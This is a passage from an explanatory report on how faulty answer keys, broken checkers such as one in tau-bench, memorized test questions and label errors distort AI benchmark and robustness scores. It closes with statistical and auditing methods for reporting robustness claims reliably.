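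Some of the corrected scores may be too high. On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and discarded the flawed ones. HLE-Physics, one of the four, shrank from 202 questions to 116, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. If the model had scored zero on the 86 discarded questions, removing them would alone have raised its score to 82%. CMT-Benchmark is better evidence, because the physicists repaired 29 questions, discarded only one and kept the same grader. GPT-5.6-Sol's score there rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, and its lead over Claude Fable 5 fell from 7.5 points to 2.

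In word-sense disambiguation, the answer key now limits what researchers can measure. The task is to choose which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or a business. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three lexicographers review items that a panel of models had flagged as doubtful. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. The best model then scored 95.6%, and the top three model families were statistically tied.

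Better annotation may not separate them, because the experts often disagree too. Their agreement on the hard items was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related meanings, both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy rose. Much of the remaining disagreement therefore concerns distinctions that experts can't make consistently.

The dataset includes a contamination canary, a distinctive marker released with the data to help check for memorized answers. A model that can reproduce this marker has probably trained on the file. A canary in the new release can't show whether a model memorized the older labels, which have been public for years. The 211 changed labels could help detect this, because a model that memorized the old labels would repeat their errors unusually often.

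### When a checker passes failed runs

In τ-bench, an agent acts as a customer-service worker. It talks to a simulated customer and changes entries in a database, and an automatic checker compares the final database with the result of a reference solution. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced how this checker produced wrong scores:

1. The checker records the database as the agent left it.
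2. It resets the database and carries out the reference solution to find out what the result should be.
3. It doesn't restore the agent's version, so the reference result stays in place.
4. Chen's own evaluation software ran the checker again after the session, and this second check compared the reference solution with itself.

An agent that only said goodbye could pass the database check. τ-bench's own software uses the result of the first check, so this fault does not affect its scores.

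Chen corrected the scores by replaying the recorded actions from 4,320 runs on a clean database. The correction turned 1,244 passes into failures and no failures into passes. The last column below follows from the two scores:

| Agent | Faulty score | Corrected score | Change | Share of failed runs that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 points | 94% |
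| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 | 91% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 | 70% |
| All runs | 94.3% | 65.5% | −28.8 | 83% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first to third, 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus. The two leading Qwen models are too close to rank. The corrected scores may still be slightly too high, because the checker also accepts a required number when it appears only as part of a longer number.

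Unlike most of ImageNet's label errors, this fault raised scores. It would also hide most of a robustness gap. If a checker passes 83% of failed runs, a 10-point drop in an agent's true success rate under a shift would be measured as a drop of only 1.7 points.

Chen also tested a shift in language. On the shopping tasks, one agent got stuck in 13.2% of runs when the simulated customer wrote in Chinese and 6.5% when the customer wrote in English. On airline tasks, it got stuck less often in Chinese (4.3%) than in English (9.7%). Someone who tested only one domain would therefore have been wrong about how language affects this agent in the other.

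A checker that passes every program can lower a model's score instead of raising it if the model's job is to find faults. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated a study of how often models reject correct programs. For one of the study's benchmarks, the released checking code defined the tests but never ran them, so defective programs could count as correct and models lost credit for rejecting them. Farrag's own audit missed another 79 defective programs.

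The errors also exaggerated how much the models' verdicts depended on the prompt. Asking for an explanation and a fix, instead of only a verdict, raised the rate of false rejections on the audited programs by 5.4 percentage points. With the further corrections, the rate rose by only 2.2 points, from 3.7% to 5.9%. But Farrag looked for the defects behind those corrections only in programs that models rejected under the longer prompt, so the smaller figure may understate the effect.

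### Memorized questions, a bad answer key or brittleness?

A model can score lower on new questions for three reasons. It may have memorized the old questions, which makes its old score too high. The new answer key may be wrong, which makes its new score too low. Or the model may be brittle, meaning that it fails after changes that should not matter. Each leaves different evidence, provided that the new questions are no harder:

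| Cause | Where the drop appears | Best check |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized questions | On questions the model could have seen in training | Alter questions published after training in the same way |
| Bad answer key | On questions where careful solvers reject the key | Have people solve both versions without seeing the key |
| Brittleness | On checked questions, even if both versions are new to the model | See whether people also do worse on the altered version |

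Cheng and colleagues have the best evidence on recent models. For each problem, they had a language model write a template and a program that computes the answer, then drew new versions. They compared GSM8K with three sets of competition problems. AIME is a widely used American high-school competition, and Beyond-AIME is at least as hard but less well known. These are averages over the 16 models:

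| Source | Original problems | New versions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 points |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 |

Errors in the answer keys can't explain the AIME results. Experts solved all 220 new competition items and accepted every answer. Eleven items only restated the original problem, but even counting just the other 209, the error rate is probably below 1.4%, which could account for about 1 point of the drop.

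Memorization is the most likely explanation. The drop is twice as large for the older AIME problems, which had more time to enter training data, and close to zero for the lesser-known set. The same pattern appeared when Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the templates. Model rankings also changed, with GLM-4.6 falling from a tie for fourth place to twelfth on AIME 2024.

The result remains uncertain, partly because each AIME year has only 30 problems and the published margin of error reflects differences between models but not between problems. New numbers may also make some problems harder, since problem writers tend to choose numbers that make a solution work out neatly. Cheng and colleagues propose applying the method to problems published after all the models were trained, which should produce no drop if memorization is the cause. They have not yet run this test.

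Huang and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison, because some of their problems come from the public training set of the MATH benchmark and others from its test set. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, scored 32.3% on the original training problems and 7.3% on simple variations of them. On the test problems, it scored 5.2% on the originals and 7.8% on the variations. Both groups had the same kind of alterations, so a bad answer key or general brittleness is unlikely to explain why the score dropped only on the training problems.

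A model's familiarity with the text of a test is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K questions, and that probability correlated only moderately (0.36) with the model's drop on GSM1k. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned them a high probability but hardly dropped, although their public training data contain a few of the questions. Adaptive overfitting, which Recht and colleagues looked for on ImageNet, can also cause a drop without training on the test questions.

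Brittleness is easier to identify when changing one part of the task removes the drop. Długosz and colleagues made such changes for the small models that had lost accuracy on *GSM-Symbolic*. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, which suggests it had trouble with larger numbers. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt first listed all the quantities, so it probably had trouble keeping track of them.

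Wrong answers can also give clues to the cause. One of Huang and colleagues' problems asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the altered version, the three give presentations in a set order and each must sit next to the previous presenter, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the two conditions as equivalent and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues attribute 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to old methods or assumptions that no longer applied, but they inspected only 20 errors. Either memorization or brittleness could produce such an error, and only a pair of problems that are both new to the model could distinguish the two causes.

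## How should an evaluator report a robustness result?

An evaluator can avoid, or at least reveal, most of these distortions by making a few decisions before looking at any scores. The steps below are in order because early choices determine which labels need checking later.

1. State whether the claim is about a drop, a gain or effective robustness. The same scores can support one of these and contradict another, and an evaluator who decides afterwards can pick whichever looks best.
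2. Name the original test set, the training data (including any pretraining) and the rule for choosing settings, and use the same rule for every method. CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models depended on the original test set, and IRM's lead on Colored MNIST depended on the selection rule.
3. Apply one relabeling protocol to both test sets, with the images shuffled together. Otherwise a difference between annotators can look like a robustness gap, as happened with ImageNetV2.
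4. Report original, lenient and strict scores together. Lenient scoring still rewards a model for repeating wrong labels, while strict scoring punishes it for anything the new annotators overlooked.
5. Give results for each kind of shift before any average. On ImageNet-Hard, the overall sign depended on the mix of sketches and ordinary photographs.
6. Include a human reference if people can do the task. If they can't, a model trained on the shifted data can show what accuracy is possible.
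7. Give intervals that cover the choice of images, the training runs and the audit of the labels.
8. Publish every model's answer to every image, so that others can rescore the comparison when the labels improve again.

Timing also matters in the third step. When Shankar and colleagues reviewed their 2,000 human-test images a second time, they changed existing labels on 239, mainly because they had learned finer class distinctions since the first review. If they had labeled all the original images first and the shifted ones a year later, the shifted set would have had better labels.

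### What separate results can reveal

Reporting results by type of class can show whether doubtful labels in one type explain a drop in accuracy. Shankar and colleagues recommend separate results for dogs, other animals and inanimate objects, because labels are most reliable for the 590 object classes. In their test, FixRes lost 5.9 points on ImageNetV2 both overall and on objects alone, while ResNet-50 lost 8.4 points overall and 9.7 on objects. Doubtful animal labels can't explain these drops, since they persist on objects, where all five people scored at least 96.7% on both the original ImageNet set and ImageNetV2.

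Reporting results separately for each shift and each measure matters just as much. Navarro and colleagues give the results for each shift in their driving data, then combine them into two scores. The quality score compares a model's errors with those of a simple baseline, and the stability score compares them with the model's own errors without a shift. When the shift involved background road users, the prediction model Wayformer had the best quality (3.10), but another model, MTR, had the best stability (0.99 against 0.92).

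Even these scores combine error rates that moved in opposite directions, so they don't show which errors became more or less common. Under that shift, Wayformer missed the true path 29% more often, but its collision rate fell by 37%, probably because the test scenes had background road users removed.

### Which intervals does a comparison need?

Two models tested on the same images share the easy images, the hard ones and many of the bad labels. A paired comparison uses this by counting only the images on which one model is right and the other wrong. If A alone is right on *a* of *N* images and B alone on *b*,

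gain = (*a* − *b*)/*N*

95% margin = 1.96 × √(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²/*N*)/*N*

Suppose only model A is right on 600 of 10,000 images and only model B is right on 400. A's accuracy is then 2.0 points higher, plus or minus 0.6. If the models score 80% and 78%, an evaluator who treats the scores as coming from separate samples would get a margin of 1.1 points instead.

This is why overlapping error bars do not show that two models are equally good. The interval for FixRes on ImageNet ran from 94.0% to 96.7%, and the interval for the most accurate person ran from 96.0% to 98.2%. Shankar and colleagues still found a significant difference (p = 0.037) with McNemar's test, which checks whether *a* and *b* differ by more than expected from fair coin flips.

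A drop usually compares accuracy on different images, so the results can't be paired image by image. They can be paired when the shifted set is made of altered copies of the original images, as in ImageNet-C. The drop is then the share of images the model stops getting right minus the share it starts getting right. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, recommend keeping the paired results, because a 10-point drop could mean 10 points of losses and no gains, or 25 points of losses and 15 of gains. They add that a model can stay right while its confidence falls below the level at which a system would accept its answer, a change that accuracy doesn't measure.

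These formulas all treat images as independent, but wildlife photos from the same camera are not, so the evaluator should resample whole cameras rather than single photos.

Confidence intervals computed over test images are enough for a claim about two finished models. A claim about a training method also needs several training runs, because the same method can produce better or worse models by chance. Suppose five pairs of runs give gains of 1.2, 2.9, 0.4, 2.6 and 1.9 points. The average gain is 1.8 points, with a margin of 1.3 from the variation between runs. Reporting only the second pair would give a gain of 2.9 points with a margin of 0.6. Because all five pairs used the same test images, the margin of 1.3 still leaves out much of the uncertainty from the choice of images. Resampling runs and images together accounts for both sources of uncertainty.

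Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per benchmark but attribute all the reported differences to the shift. Single runs can't support that conclusion, although differences as large as Wayformer's lead over the simple baseline are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Where should the audit go?

When two models give the same answer for an image, correcting its label cannot change the difference between their accuracies, because both models are right or both are wrong. An evaluator who wants to know whether a gain is real should therefore audit the images where the models' answers differ, including those where neither answer matches the current label.

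Take the 10,000 images again, and suppose that on another 500 both models miss the label with different answers. The answers then differ on 1,500 images. An invented audit of all of them, in which no image has two valid answers, finds the following:

| Original labels | Images | Only A is really right | Only B is really right | Neither is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matches | 600 | 510 | 90 | 0 |
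| Only B matches | 400 | 20 | 380 | 0 |
| Neither matches | 500 | 50 | 50 | 400 |
| Total | 1,500 | 580 | 520 | 400 |

A had matched a wrong label on 90 images and B on only 20, as might happen if A had trained on ImageNet's labels and B had not. The three ways of scoring now give different results:

| Scoring | Only A gets credit | Only B gets credit | A's gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
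| Original | 600 | 400 | 2.0 points | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| Lenient | 560 | 430 | 1.3 | 0.7 to 1.9 |
| Strict | 580 | 520 | 0.6 | −0.05 to 1.25 |

Under strict scoring, the interval includes zero. A may still be the better model, by as much as 1.25 points, but the test no longer shows that it is. Images with two valid answers could change the result further. If B's answer were also valid on 60 of the images credited to A alone, the gain would be zero.

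The audit has to cover each model's successes as well as its failures. Suppose A's developers had checked only the 900 images that A seemed to get wrong. They would have found the errors in the last two groups but missed the 90 in the first, and A's gain would have risen to 2.4 points.

People in the human test by Shankar and colleagues took about a minute per image on average. At that pace, one trained person would need 27 hours for the 1,500 images and 180 hours for all 10,000. Judging two proposed answers should be faster than choosing among 1,000 classes, which is what the people in that test did.

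An evaluator who can't afford 1,500 checks can sample from each of the three groups. Each checked image counts as +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is, and 0 otherwise. Then

estimated gain = sum over groups of (group size × average in the sample) / *N*

With 300 checks, divided in proportion to group size, the audit adds a margin of about 0.9 points. Combining this with the 0.65-point margin from the choice of images gives a total of about 1.1 points. If the evaluator instead drew the 300 images from the whole test set and used them to correct the measured gain, the audit's margin would be about 2.6 points, because 85% of the checks would fall on images that cannot affect the gain. Reducing that margin to 0.9 points would take about 2,200 checks.

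The other 8,500 images still affect each model's accuracy, and therefore its drop. An evaluator who also reports drops needs a random sample of those images from both test sets. Reporting effective robustness takes even more work, because corrections move the fitted line and the evaluator has to rescore every model used to fit it.

Lin and colleagues automate the choice of which labels to check. After each check, their method predicts the remaining corrections and samples more often from large groups whose labels are uncertain and affect the score. It weights each result by the inverse of its probability of selection, so a bad prediction widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

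Estimating ImageNet's error rate to within 2 points this way took a median of 1,394 checks, compared with 1,539 when the same method chose images at random. The saving was larger on the wildlife records, where errors cluster (603 checks against 814). It was even larger, 36% to 71%, for five scores that are more complicated, such as label precision in the three worst-labeled classes. The experiments did not include comparisons between models, but one model's gain over another is also an average over images, so the method should work there too.

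Their intervals also remain valid whenever the auditor stops. Someone who looks at an ordinary interval after every batch and stops once it excludes zero will report too many false gains. A version of the method that relies on a statistical model needs fewer checks, only 250 for one biodiversity score. Its intervals contained the true value at the planned stopping point in 96 of 100 simulated audits, but in 29 they missed it at some earlier or later point.

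### Can AI models do the audit?

Guo measured how well Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, acting as joint judges, find wrong labels. Precision is the share of rejected labels that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that the judges reject. ReImageNet supplied the correct answers for the first three rows and one human volunteer for the last two:

| Images | Labels that are wrong | Precision | Recall |
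|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, selected by failure screens | 50% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet, random | 11% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet-Hard, from ImageNet | 32% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-Hard, other sources | 41% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Guo had required a precision of at least 0.80 and a recall of at least 0.50. The judges met both thresholds on the screened images but neither on random ones. Precision was lower on random images because they contain far fewer wrong labels to find, not because the judges were more careless with correct labels. The published figures imply that they wrongly rejected about 3% of the correct labels among random images and 11% among screened ones.

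The judges still compare fairly well with older methods. On the screened images, ReaL's human raters found 81% of the wrong labels, more than the judges did, but only 68% of the labels they rejected were wrong by ReImageNet's standard. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, people confirmed 51% of the labels that an algorithm had flagged as errors across ten datasets.

Low recall matters more for a robustness claim, because missed errors leave a false gain in place. If the judges in the invented audit had a recall of 0.68 and never rejected a correct label, A's gain would have fallen only to about 1.0 point (interval 0.4 to 1.7). At ImageNet-A's recall of 0.07, it would have stayed at 1.9. In both cases the evaluator would have reported a gain that the full audit does not support.

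Correcting for the judges' error rates failed on ImageNet-A, and it can fail even on ImageNet's own images. Guo tried it on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, where 32.4% of the sampled labels were wrong. The correction gave a correct estimate of that share when it used error rates measured on random ImageNet images, but it gave 5.8% and 14.1% when it used rates measured on two screened sets.

AI judges are useful for finding suspicious labels, but people should decide the correct labels for images on which two models differ. People should also check a random sample of the labels the judges accepted, to estimate how many errors the judges missed. The judge should not be related to either model in the comparison. Volkov and colleagues warn that a benchmark annotated by the models it evaluates may measure agreement with the annotator rather than ability.

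Human auditors also need to be tested on controls with known answers, because repeated images only measure consistency. Guo's volunteer gave the same answer on all 12 repeated images they could decide both times, but missed 4 of the 14 mislabeled controls.

### Where do the published recommendations disagree?

The main recommendations and tools serve different purposes, and their costs vary widely:

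| Source | What it offers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | Multi-label accuracy under one protocol, with a human reference | Three people for three months to review 40,683 images; a median of 36 hours for each of five people tested |
| Engstrom and colleagues | A fresh measurement of how recognizable both test sets are | 40 crowd workers per class, or about $8,000 to $9,200 in pay |
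| Volkov and colleagues | ReImageNet, and a method of repeated annotation | Seven trained annotators for 50,000 images, with a second pass under way |
| Guo | ScreenAudit, which predicts the error rate after a failure screen | Little beyond running the models, but not yet released in November 2026 |
| Lin and colleagues | A choice of which labels to check, and when to stop | About 600 to 1,400 expert checks for an image dataset's error rate to within 2 points |

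Researchers disagree about which score to report. Shankar and colleagues recommend multi-label accuracy. Volkov and colleagues use it too, but warn that it is more permissive than the single-label scores of the past decade and can't be compared with them. They also test models on crops of the images that each contain exactly one annotated object, so that only one answer is right. EVA-02 leads SigLIP2-g by 2.4 points on whole images but trails it by 1.1 on the crops.

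The crops leave out every object whose box overlaps another, so they cover only 38,628 of the 96,051 annotated boxes. Multi-label accuracy is therefore the better main score, and the crops are best treated as a separate test.

The groups also differ on who should label images. Engstrom and colleagues need many ordinary workers to measure selection frequency, and they included images of other classes in every batch to catch careless workers. Volkov and colleagues argue that crowd workers are poorly suited to fine distinctions between classes, and that trained annotators with help from AI models produce the best labels now possible at this scale. Both can be right, because Engstrom's group measures how recognizable an image is, while Volkov's determines what it shows.

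It is less clear whether annotators should see model suggestions. Volkov and colleagues show them without naming the model, but admit that they may still influence the labels, while Guo's volunteer saw no suggestions. For a comparison of two models, a sensible compromise is to show both models' answers, the original label and a few plausible alternatives in random order, without revealing their sources. Shankar and colleagues did something similar when they mixed random model predictions with people's answers before the final review.

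ScreenAudit is for people who build benchmarks. It applies the curve described earlier and gives a range of 4 points either way. That range comes from screens run on ImageNet's own images and was too narrow for ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10. Guo also asks developers to report accuracy on corrected labels beside the original accuracy figure, and maintainers to publish corrected answers.

### How much evidence does each claim need?

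| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model's measured accuracy drops by 10 points | The same scoring on both test sets, with an interval over images |
| The model has a robustness gap of 10 points | Also one relabeling protocol for both sets, and evidence that they are equally hard, such as a human reference |
| Model A is better than model B on this shifted set | A paired interval that excludes zero after people have checked the images on which the models differ |
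| This method improves accuracy under this shift | Also several training runs, with the same pretraining and selection rule for every method |
| This method improves effective robustness | Also a named original test set, a close-fitting line through listed baseline models, and corrected labels on both sets for all of them |
| The gain comes from handling the shift and not from resisting noisy training labels | Also a comparison with clean training labels |
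| This method improves robustness in general | Separate gains on several kinds of shift, including some that nobody used to develop the method |
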